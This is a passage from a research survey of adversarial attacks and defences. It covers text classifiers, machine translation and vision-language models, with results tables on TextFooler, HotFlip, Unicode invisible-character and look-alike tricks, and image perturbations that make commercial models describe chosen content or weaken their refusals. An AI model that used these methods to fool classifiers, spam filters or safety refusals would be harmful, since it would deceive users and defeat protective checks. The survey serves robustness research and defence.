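Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, reached a much less favourable result. They suspected that people call two sentences "similar" because most of the words are the same, so they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of an older attack that searches for synonyms with a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. In one review, "romantic ride" had become "sappy motorbike". A grammar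 checker found more errors in half of TextFooler's texts than in the originals. People could tell altered reviews from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then tightened the limits until people on average agreed that the meaning was intact. Both the swapped words and the whole texts had to be much closer to the originals, and the grammar checker had to find no new errors. The next table gives the share of attacks on BERT that succeeded. In SNLI and MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first.

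| Texts | Original TextFooler | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Film reviews, full length | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs, MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Removing the limit on word similarity had the largest effect, raising success rates to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar check added less than two percentage points.

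Morris and colleagues tested whether a better search would find valid examples that TextFooler missed by running the genetic algorithm on the one-sentence reviews under the same strict limits. It succeeded 12.0% of the time, only slightly more often than TextFooler, although it used about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27. BERT therefore seems fairly robust to synonyms that really preserve the meaning. The result doesn't cover paraphrases of whole sentences, and some attackers, such as spammers, can tolerate bad grammar.

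A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), showed 378 people reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. Participants recognised the correct sentiment in 71.9% of the altered reviews, compared with 88.8% of the originals, but the results varied widely between attacks. The figure was 85.9% for TextFooler, not significantly below the originals, and only 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, which is close to guessing. BAE and CLARE both use a language model to fill in a missing word, and a word that fits the sentence can still reverse its meaning, as when "good" becomes "bad". The classifier's new label may well be right for such texts.

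The participants also marked 60.3% of the altered reviews as changed by a computer. They had been told what to look for, so ordinary readers would probably notice less. Whether noticeable changes matter depends on the purpose of the attack. TextFooler's reviews mostly kept their sentiment, which is enough to show that a sentiment classifier is wrong. But a phishing message also has to sound natural to its victim, and Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the attacks they tested are impractical where people read the text.

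### Correcting the spelling first

A spelling checker can undo many character edits before the classifier processes the text. It can detect HotFlip's swaps because each one must produce a word outside the vocabulary. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues put a word-recognition model in front of BERT. A single well-chosen character edit had reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the word-recognition model raised it to 75%.

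The remaining errors are hard to avoid when a misspelling has several plausible corrections. "Taln" could stand for "talk", "tall" or "tale", and the right one can be identified only from context. Invisible or look-alike characters cause further problems. Spelling correction also does nothing against TextFooler, because its replacements are all correctly spelled.

### Training on altered texts

HotFlip is fast enough for adversarial training because one gradient provides all the swaps for a training text. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier in several ways, then compared the versions by attacking each with HotFlip's slower, stronger search.

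| Training | Errors on unaltered texts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 98.2% |
| With random character swaps | 8.6% | 95.6% |
| With noise added to character embeddings | 8.0% | 87.4% |
| With HotFlip swaps | 7.7% | 69.3% |

Training on HotFlip swaps made the classifier slightly more accurate on unaltered texts too, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. One reason, as with FGSM training on images, is that the attack used in training was weaker than the one used in testing.

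Training on texts altered by TextFooler has produced conflicting results. Jin and colleagues added such texts to BERT's training data, and its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on one-sentence film reviews. Morris and colleagues repeated the test on the same kind of reviews with five random starts and found no significant change. Both groups generated the altered texts only once, against an earlier version of the model, so the model trained on them may have different weak points.

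Generating thousands of altered texts at every training step would take too long, so many researchers perturb the embeddings instead, using small gradient steps as with images. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, compared several such methods using BERT and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. Under attack by TextFooler, BERT's accuracy was 6.3% after ordinary training, 12.6% after training with PGD on the embeddings, and 10.8% after training with FreeLB, a faster method. The gains are small, perhaps because a real synonym can be much further from the original word in the embedding space than the perturbations used in training.

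### Votes over masked copies

Random masking applies randomised smoothing to words. It makes many copies of a text, hides random words in each, and returns the label the classifier gives most often.

Suppose each word has a 90% chance of being hidden, and the classifier labels 75% of the copies of a review "positive". If an attacker changes two words, both are hidden in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the copies, which look the same as they would without the attack. The attacker can therefore influence at most 19% of the votes, so "positive" keeps at least 56%. A third changed word could lower this to 48%, which is less than half, so the certificate covers only two changed words.

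Certificates of this size cover few word changes. TextFooler changed about 13 words in the average IMDB review, and only 25% of the copies would hide all 13. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) lists results for many defences against TextFooler on these reviews. BERT's accuracy under attack was 10.3% without a defence and 22.0% with RanMASK, which uses random masking. It was 9.5% with SAFER, which takes a vote over copies with random synonyms. Text-CRS, a more recent voting method with certificates, reached 84.4%. These are accuracies under one attack, and the share of reviews with a certificate can be lower.

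### Certificates for every combination of synonyms

Interval bounds can cover every combination of synonyms from a list. If each word in a 20-word review has eight allowed synonyms, there are 9²⁰, or about 12 billion billion, versions of the review, which is too many to test. The method instead finds the lowest and highest value of each embedding entry across a word and its synonyms, then passes these ranges through the network as it would for pixels.

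The ranges also include embeddings that no allowed word has. If "superb" has the embedding (0.8, 0.3) and "splendid" has (0.6, 0.5), the ranges also cover (0.6, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.5). The method can therefore fail to certify a prediction that no allowed substitution would change. Training a network to keep its ranges narrow also lowers its accuracy on unaltered text. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, the accuracy of a small convolutional network on unaltered IMDB reviews fell from 89.7% with ordinary training to 81.7% with interval-bound training, while its accuracy under three synonym attacks rose from less than 3% to about 76%.

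The guarantee covers only word swaps from the defender's list of synonyms. TextFooler and other attacks use their own lists, and Bouri and Saoud point out that a real attacker need not keep to the defender's. A related method also handles other kinds of edits, but it works well only for up to two changed words.

### Making a model less sensitive

Bouri and Saoud propose limiting how strongly a network can react to its input. For each output i and input value j, they compute a number Mᵢⱼ that the size of the slope ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ never exceeds. These numbers form a growth bound matrix. If an attacker changes the input values by δⱼ, output i can change by at most

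Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · |δⱼ|

Suppose a network has two input values, and the output changes by at most 0.5 per unit change in the first and 2 per unit change in the second. Changing the inputs by 0.1 and 0.2 then moves the output by at most 0.5 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.45. Training adds the sum of all the bounds to the loss, so the network learns to keep them small.

The convolutional network trained this way had a clean accuracy of 90.2% and an accuracy of 76.3% to 84.3% under the three attacks. Its accuracy under attack was at least as good as with interval-bound training, which lowers clean accuracy. Training was also about eleven times faster for a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word. The method was less effective for S4, another type of network, whose accuracy under attack stayed between 43% and 53%.

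With BERT, Bouri and Saoud report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler, against 92.1% on unaltered reviews. This result needs a harder test. They derive the bounds for three types of network but not for BERT, which they use to supply embeddings to a network they can bound. Changing one word can alter BERT's embeddings for the whole text, and the matrix doesn't limit that change. TextFooler also relies on small shifts in the classifier's scores to choose its edits, so a defence that flattens the scores could make the attack fail without removing the adversarial examples, much as gradient masking can make PGD fail.

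Their 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB also appears to be a measurement, since their results give the same figure as the accuracy under one of the attacks. The 16.7-point lead they claim over interval bounds is the gap under that attack.

Wang and colleagues change the embeddings instead. In BERT's last layer, the tokens of a text often vary mostly along one direction, and the researchers suspect that attacks exploit it. With X for the table of token embeddings and v for that direction, written as a column of length 1, their module computes

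X − (X · v) · vᵀ

If v points along the first axis, an embedding of (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). The module has no weights of its own, and training then proceeds as usual, without adversarial examples. The table gives BERT's accuracy before and during a TextFooler attack.

| Texts | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Direction removed, clean | Direction removed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, SST-2 | 92.1% | 6.3% | 90.9% | 30.4% |
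| Film reviews, MR | 85.6% | 5.4% | 85.6% | 25.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 97.4% | 25.3% | 96.8% | 67.9% |

On all three sets, the module outperformed the embedding-based training methods and required less computation. It helped far less with Qwen2.5, a newer language model that generates text, whose accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler rose only from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing five directions raised that accuracy to 13.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger generative models spread the relevant information over more directions. The three attacks in their main tests date from 2018 and 2019 and were not designed to defeat this module.

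### Cleaning text with diffusion

Purification defences also exist for text, though they only loosely resemble those for images. The earliest hides some words and has a language model fill the gaps, in the hope that ordinary words will replace the attacker's. MaskPure repeats this several times with different random gaps. DiffuseDef is closer to DiffPure. It adds noise to the classifier's internal values for a text, removes the noise in several steps, and averages the results of several runs.

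All three defences improve accuracy under common attacks, according to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, June 2026), a survey of fifty papers on diffusion models in attacks and defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published adaptive attack on any of the three that uses diffusion or follows gradients through the cleaning step, so nobody knows how much of the reported robustness would survive an attacker who knows about the cleaning.

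The attacks that followed gradients through DiffPure give reason to doubt DiffuseDef. Defences that fill gaps with whole words would be harder to attack this way, because choosing a word has no usable gradient, so an attacker would need an approximation or many queries. DiffuseDef's denoising steps lack that protection because they work on continuous values.

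## What do altered characters do to machine translation?

Random typos badly damaged the translations produced by 2017 systems, but large translation models now handle them much better. Deliberate edits are a separate problem because an attacker can alter a few characters to remove or replace a particular word in the translation. Invisible characters can also change a model's input without changing what a person sees.

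### How a translation is produced and scored

A translation model splits the source text x into units, which may be words, tokens or single characters, and then produces the translation one unit at a time. At each step t, it gives every possible next unit a probability

p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The probability a translation model gives each word depends on the source text and the words it has already produced, so one mistranslated word can also cause errors in the words after it.

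A sentence has many good translations, so researchers can't simply mark an output right or wrong. The usual score, BLEU, counts how many short runs of words in the output also occur in a human translation, and penalises output that is too short. It runs from 0 to 100 and gives no credit for synonyms.

### Typos, scrambled words and human errors

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested systems that translate from French, German and Czech into English. Nematus splits words into tokens, char2char processes single characters, and charCNN computes a list of numbers for each word from its letters. The researchers altered transcripts of TED talks in five ways:

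- Swap two neighbouring letters inside each word, so that "noise" becomes "nosie".
- Shuffle all letters except the first and last, as in "nisoe".
- Shuffle all letters, as in "iones".
- Replace one letter in each word with a neighbour on the keyboard, as in "noide".
- Replace words with real misspellings, taken from Wikipedia's edit histories and from texts by language learners.

The table gives BLEU scores for French and German.

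| Source text | French, charCNN | German, charCNN | German, char2char | German, Nematus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 42.5 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 34.2 |
| Swapped letters | 10.5 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Keyboard typos | 8.3 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Fully scrambled words | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Human errors | 17.4 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 10.7 |

Shuffling only the middle letters reduced the French score to 9.7, and the losses for Czech were similar. Human errors look milder than the artificial ones, but they affected only about 40% of the French and German words, because the collections of human errors had no misspellings for the rest. Every system still lost more than half its score to them.

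People handle text with altered characters far better than translation models do. A native German speaker correctly translated a paragraph with scrambled letters. Given the same paragraph, Nematus copied most of the scrambled words into its output, and char2char produced the same meaningless phrase about Cambridge twice.

Spelling correction helped only a little. Real misspellings reduced Google Translate's score on French from 43.3 to 16.7, and accepting the first suggestion from Google's spelling checker raised it to 21.4. In Czech, where a misspelling often has many possible corrections, the checker lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2.

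### Ignoring letter order or training on errors

Belinkov and Bisk's simplest remedy was to represent each word by the average of its letters' embeddings. Scrambling a word's letters then has no effect, but "form" and "from" get the same representation. The model scored 34.3 on French, scrambled or not, compared with 42.5 for charCNN on unaltered text. Keyboard typos still reduced its score to 4.3, and on Czech it scored only 3.7 even without errors, possibly because Czech words have many different endings.

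They also trained charCNN on text with errors. The next table gives its BLEU scores on French.

| Training text | Unaltered | Swapped letters | Fully scrambled | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Fully scrambled | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
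| Mixture of all three | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on full scrambles also protected against swapped letters, which are a milder form of scrambling. Otherwise, training on one kind of error hardly helped against another, and sometimes made it worse. Training on the mixture protected against all of them but lowered the score on unaltered text by 5.5 points.

Training on artificial errors did little to help models translate text with human ones. Of about 40 real German misspellings that Belinkov and Bisk examined, roughly a third followed the sound of the word, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and another third left out letters. Their artificial errors included neither kind. The 36.0 for training on human errors may be too high, because the training and test errors came from the same collection and some misspellings occurred in both.

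Unlike earlier work, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that adding artificial errors to the training text made a newer type of network significantly better at translating text with many real misspellings.

### Removing or replacing one word

In 2017, Israel wrongly arrested a Palestinian after Facebook's translation system turned "good morning" in Arabic into "attack them". The system had confused the Arabic word with another that differs by one character. Nobody had attacked the system, but *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) points out that an attacker could aim for such errors, which are much more dangerous than nonsensical translations.

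One attack on machine translation extends HotFlip, which uses the gradient to rank character edits. It has full access to the weights of the target network, which is similar to charCNN. To remove a word from the translation, the attack looks for edits that raise the loss on that word, regardless of their effect on the rest of the sentence. To replace the word with another, it looks for edits that lower the loss on the new word. It rejects edits that create a known word, because changing "Nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), for example, should change the translation.

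In one German sentence, altering "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the English translation. The system was not very good even before the alteration, though, as it had already translated the man's other profession, violin maker, as "wizard maker".

The advantage of chosen edits over random ones depends on the attacker's goal. When Ebrahimi and colleagues edited every word once just to lower BLEU, choosing the edits often made little difference. Inserting a character into each French word reduced the score to 4.7 with chosen insertions and 4.9 with random ones. For German, random swaps did slightly more damage than chosen ones. But removing a particular word from the translation of a French sentence took an average of 1.9 edits and about 2,300 queries with chosen edits, compared with 7.7 edits and 8,900 queries with random ones.

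Replacing a word is much harder, because a translation model has tens of thousands of words to choose from. Ebrahimi and colleagues sometimes succeeded when the new word was the model's second choice, but when it was the hundredth choice, their success rate was less than a tenth as high. To turn "competition" into "throwaway" in the translation, the attack changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which is too garbled to pass for a typo.

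They then trained the French network on different kinds of edits, with these BLEU scores:

| Training text | Unaltered | Human errors | Keyboard typos | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 37.5 | 19.2 | 12.1 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| With random edits | 34.5 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| With chosen edits | 37.2 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 31.9 |
| With chosen edits, scrambled words and human errors | 37.8 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 |

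Training on chosen edits protected equally well against random ones, but training on random edits left the network weak against chosen ones. Part of that weakness comes from the test, because the attack on this network started from text that already contained random edits. Training on chosen edits took three times as long as ordinary training. The final tests used the same quick attack as the training, with one edit per word, so a longer search might do more damage.

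Training on random edits also helped less in a later test. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained the part of CLIP that processes text and used it to sort news reports by topic. Training on random one-character edits raised its accuracy under edits chosen to mislead it by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 18.7 for training on edits found by a search.

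### When the translation ought to change

If an attacker changes the meaning of the source, a good translation should change too, so a low BLEU score alone doesn't prove that an attack has exposed a fault. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that a successful attack must preserve the source's meaning and destroy the translation's.

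They measure both with a similarity score s between 0 and 1. With y for the human translation, M(x) for the model's translation of the original and M(x′) for its translation of the altered text, the relative loss is

d = (s(y, M(x)) − s(y, M(x′))) / s(y, M(x))

They set d to 0 if the score doesn't fall. An attack succeeds if

s(x, x′) + d > 1

To succeed, an attack must damage the translation more than the source. Suppose a typo leaves the source with a similarity of 0.9 and lowers the translation's score from 0.6 to 0.45. Then d is 0.25, the sum is 1.15, and the attack succeeds. If replacing a word does the same damage to the translation but lowers the source's similarity to 0.7, the sum is 0.95 and the attack fails.

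BLEU is a poor choice for s because one typo makes a whole word count as different. Michel and colleagues compared several scores with human ratings of sentence pairs. For French, BLEU had a 0.42 correlation with the ratings, while chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, reached 0.59.

The table uses chrF to compare three attacks on a French-to-English model that splits words into tokens. Each attack replaced three words or tokens per sentence. Results are on a scale of 0 to 100, and an attack needs a total above 100 to succeed.

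| Allowed replacements | Similarity of source | Loss in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the vocabulary | 72.65 | 25.28 | 97.93 |
| The ten closest embeddings | 76.54 | 18.63 | 95.17 |
| The same letters in a different order | 87.99 | 17.85 | 105.84 |

Unrestricted replacement damaged the translation most, but only by damaging the source more. In one example, it changed the French for "Why do this?" to the French for "building do this?", while the letter swap changed "Pourquoi" to "Puorquoi". Letter swaps were the only attack whose average total was above 100 for every model and language. The comparison favours them somewhat, since chrF scores a misspelled word higher than a synonym with different letters.

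Edits that preserve the meaning also make better training data. When Michel and colleagues trained a French-to-English model only on sentences with swapped letters, the relative loss under that attack fell from 23.6% to 15.7%, and the model's scores on unaltered text barely changed. Training on unrestricted replacements made the model slightly more vulnerable and lowered its scores on unaltered text, because many altered sentences no longer matched their translations.

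### Characters that readers can't see

Computers store text as a series of numeric codes, defined by a standard called Unicode, and the screen shows the result. Two different series of codes can look identical. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, exploit this in four ways:

- An invisible character, such as the zero-width space, takes up no room on the screen. An attacker can put it in the middle of "pay" without changing how the word looks.
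- A look-alike is a different character with the same shape. The Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a" but has another code.
- A reordering code makes the screen display characters in a different order from the stored one. After a right-to-left override, the stored letters "olleh" appear as "hello".
- A deletion code, such as a backspace, hides another character. If the stored text is "pax", a backspace and "y", some programs display "pay".

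These codes have legitimate uses. As *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains, the right-to-left override supports scripts written in that direction, and the zero-width non-joiner keeps two letters from merging into one shape.

The codes are applied when the text is displayed on a screen, but a language model receives them as part of its input. According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), the altered words become wrong tokens or a generic "unknown" token. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, because differential evolution, the search method behind the one-pixel attack, can find the most damaging places for a limited number of edits using only the model's scores.

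Boucher and colleagues report that three such edits are enough to make most models functionally useless. Their attacks worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google and on open models published by Facebook, IBM and HuggingFace.

The damage depends on how much the edits change the tokens. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) measured this for models that choose between several options. One model lost 72% of its right answers when a zero-width space was added after every character, and 57% when every possible letter was replaced with a Cyrillic look-alike. It lost only 2.6% with a right-to-left override, which left the tokens almost unchanged. Across 16 kinds of edit, the growth in the number of tokens had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the share of right answers lost. These edits followed fixed rules, so an attacker who chose their positions might need far fewer edits.

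Attackers already use such characters. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes phishing messages from 2018 that used zero-width characters inside malicious web addresses to get past Microsoft's Office 365 filters. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible characters and look-alikes survive in text messages and look the same on Android phones and iPhones.

### Filters and models that process pictures of text

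Boucher and colleagues conclude that language systems need to clean their input. Unicode normalisation, which converts equivalent characters to one standard form, turns full-width letters into ordinary ones but leaves zero-width spaces and Cyrillic look-alikes unchanged. A filter therefore needs further rules to delete invisible characters, replace look-alikes and apply any reordering or deletion codes before translation.

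Such rules can damage text in languages that need these characters. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner inside ordinary words, so deleting it everywhere introduces spelling errors. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike would corrupt Russian text, where "сор" is a word for litter that looks exactly like the English "cop". A translation service can reduce the damage by replacing look-alikes only in words that mix two alphabets, but then a word made entirely of look-alikes gets through.

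Another defence is to render the text as an image and train the translation model on it. Invisible characters then disappear, look-alikes become identical, and reordered letters appear in the order a person sees. Persian keeps its correct letter shapes, because the image shows the effect of the non-joiner. But the model has to use context to tell "сор" from "cop". The main drawback is the training required. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) points out that developers can't add such a design to an existing pretrained model.

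### Newer models and random typos

Peters and Martins tested whether such measures are still needed for ordinary typos. They compared OPUS, a family of small models that each translate one language pair, with three larger systems. NLLB is a translation model for 202 languages, Tower is a language model adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general language model from OpenAI. None of the open models used techniques designed to make them robust.

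The researchers measured translation quality with COMET, which uses a neural network to compare a translation with the source and a human translation. They put typos into 10% to 100% of the words and fitted a line to the results. The table gives the estimated loss in COMET points for English-to-French translation if every word has a typo.

| Model | Score without typos | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
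|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 47.4 | 73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 |

The four models translate unaltered text almost equally well, but OPUS loses about 9 to 36 times as many points as GPT-3.5 when the text contains typos. GPT-3.5 does worse on Korean, losing 20.9 points when it translates text with swapped letters into English.

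The reason for the improvement is unclear. Size and multilingual training don't fully explain it, because M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion weights, was nearly as fragile as OPUS, while an NLLB model of about the same size was much more robust.

Spelling correction has become less useful as models have improved. When at least half the words had typos, a large correction model raised OPUS's scores by more than 40 points but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. On Reddit posts, where only about 2% of English words are misspelled, correcting the text first lowered every system's score by at least one point.

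Typos can still make language models perform worse on other tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that performance fell steadily as typos increased, most of all in tasks that require reasoning, such as mathematics problems. Typos had much less effect on models' ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### Chosen edits against newer translation models

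Robustness to random typos says little about an attacker who picks the edits, and Peters and Martins didn't test one. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, developed an attack for models whose possible answers aren't a fixed list, and extended it to translation. For classification, it works as follows:

1. Send 50 texts to the target model and collect its answers.
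2. Sort the texts and answers into groups with similar meanings.
3. Train a substitute classifier to predict the group of a text.
4. Change the words that matter most to the substitute, pushing each text towards the group furthest from its meaning.

The attacker then sends the altered texts to the target. With one query per text, the attack changed the answer for up to 50.8% of texts in classification tests on models including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. For translation, Wang and colleagues report relative losses in BLEU up to 0.64 higher than those of earlier attacks. That figure measures only the damage to the translation, so under Michel and colleagues' rule, it is evidence of a fault in the model only if the altered source texts kept their meaning.

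## Are current vision-language and large language models still vulnerable?

Current vision-language and large language models are still vulnerable. In tests published in October and November 2026, small changes to a picture made commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe things that weren't in it, even though the attackers had no access to the models' weights. Success rates varied widely with the model, the perturbation budget and the definition of success. Larger language models aren't consistently harder to fool with altered text unless developers also train them on adversarial examples.

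### How a language model reads an image

A vision-language model takes an image and a text, such as a question, and answers in text. It typically works in three steps:

1. An image encoder cuts the image into patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each.
2. A projection converts these vectors into the format of the language model's token embeddings.
3. The language model processes the image vectors together with the embeddings of the question, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next.

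An attacker who has the model's weights can follow the gradient of any token's score back through all three steps to the pixels. Image vectors don't have to match any token, so the attacker can adjust the image input continuously, even though the model's text input is discrete.

In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrated such an attack on PaliGemma 2, an open Google model. The picture showed a red traffic light, the question was always "should I stop or go?", and the model correctly answered "stop". NVIDIA assumed an attacker who has the complete model, knows the question and can change only the image. The attack used PGD to lower the loss

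L = z(stop) − z(go)

where z is a token's score for being the next word. PaliGemma 2 always gave the token with the highest score as its answer.

| PGD step | Score for "stop" | Score for "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 |

If these were the only two possible answers, softmax would give "go" a probability of 21% at step 4, 98.5% at step 8 and over 99.9% at step 20.

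The same method made the model answer "eject". A vision-language model is in effect a classifier with one class per token, so an attacker can make it give answers that the designers of the surrounding software never planned for. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues report in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) that altered images can also weaken a model's refusal to produce harmful content.

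NVIDIA also optimised a small square to imitate a sticker, but it worked only when placed with pixel precision. AI agents that operate a computer may be easier targets, because shadows and camera noise don't affect an advertisement in a screenshot.

### Attacks on CLIP and captioning models

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and it is trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's vector u with the vector v of a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a cat", and chooses the label with the highest cosine similarity:

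sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖₂ · ‖v‖₂)

Many larger models contain a CLIP encoder, so a perturbation made for CLIP may also work on them.

In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked three sizes of CLIP on ImageNet. Perturbations of at most 2/255, half the usual limit for ImageNet, reduced accuracy from 76–78% to 0% for all three. This fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that the images CLIP confidently matches to a caption vary in almost every possible direction.

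An attacker can choose a whole sentence and make a captioning model produce it. The universal attack in *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) changed 7 of an image's 577 patches, about 1.2% of the picture, and produced the chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time.

### From open models to commercial ones

Outsiders don't have the weights of commercial models, so they rely on transfer. The attacker picks a source picture and a target picture, then changes the source until several open image encoders give the two similar vectors. With E₁ to Eₘ for the encoders and xₜ for the target picture, the attack maximises

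(1/m) · Σᵢ sim(Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(xₜ)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker then sends the altered picture to the commercial model and asks what it shows. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), the source picture showed a pizza and the target showed elephants. GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described elephants.

Shahgir, Khan and colleagues tested the most recent models in *Beyond Random Starts* (November 2026). Transfer attacks usually start from random noise and need hundreds of gradient steps. The team trained a small network on 50,400 image pairs to produce a better starting perturbation, which an existing attack then refined in 300 steps using five open encoders. The perturbation budget was 16/255, four times the usual budget for ImageNet.

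Each model described both the altered picture and the target picture. Another language model then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives success rates on 3,000 pairs of pictures.

| Model | Random start | Learned start |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.9% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26.2% | 30.6% |
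| Six open models, average | 65.3% | 70.0% |

The attack's success rate also depends on the images. With the learned start, it succeeded against GPT-6.1 Sol on 37% of ImageNet pairs from the classes used to train the network, but on only 17% of pairs from ObjectNet, a different collection of photographs.

These attacks counted as successful only if the model gave the particular description the attacker wanted. In a February 2026 test on the older Claude 3.5, *SGHA-Attack* (2026) fooled the model 67% of the time but obtained the chosen description only 26% of the time. The rates in the table therefore probably understate how often an altered picture would cause any mistake.

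None of these tests covers GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and no public test of it has turned up.

### How much the budget and the scoring matter

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested several budgets on 100 pairs of pictures in October 2026. Their attack first finds which parts of the source picture matter most to the model. It covers one area at a time with a grey square, asks three questions about the result, and measures how the answers change. It then concentrates the perturbation on the most influential areas. This takes 121 queries per picture and costs $0.15 to $0.21.

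They counted a similarity score of 0.3 as a success, a looser threshold than the 0.5 used by Shahgir and colleagues. The last column shows the same attack's results at the 0.5 threshold.

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% | 82% | 97% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11% | 46% | 85% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 5% | 70% | 31% |

A budget of 16/255 lets every pixel value change by up to about 6% of the full range. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy call the altered images visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they base this on measures of pixel differences, not on tests with viewers. At 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, the attack rarely worked on two of the three models.

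Shahgir and colleagues found a similar drop on open models. With three encoders and a learned start, their attack succeeded 69.0% of the time at 16/255 and 25.4% at 8/255. They didn't report results for the commercial models at 8/255.

The looser threshold may be reasonable. Three people judged 300 of the models' answers without seeing the automatic scores, and by majority vote found that 77.7% matched the target picture, close to the 79.3% under the 0.3 threshold. But the measured success rate also depends on the scoring model. When Shahgir and colleagues replaced theirs with GPT-6.1 Terra, the rate on open models rose from 76.2% to 85.3% for the same descriptions of ImageNet pictures.

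An attacker doesn't need to query the target to find the influential areas. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used the open model Qwen3-VL for that step, the attack still succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the step that finds those areas, success on Claude fell from 70% to 19%.

These differences make it hard to say whether newer models are safer. *DarkLLM* (May 2026) tested several models against an attack called M-Attack, which succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-4o, 66% on GPT-4.1 and 34% on GPT-5-mini. Its success rate was 53% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% on Gemini 3 Flash. These results suggest some improvement, although GPT-5-mini is a smaller kind of model than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. However, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a 96% success rate for M-Attack on GPT-5, using several encoders and the looser threshold.

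Rankings of the companies also vary between tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest of the three commercial models to fool in October, and Claude Opus 5.5 was the easiest in November. The two tests used different attacks, so they don't show that the newer Claude is weaker.

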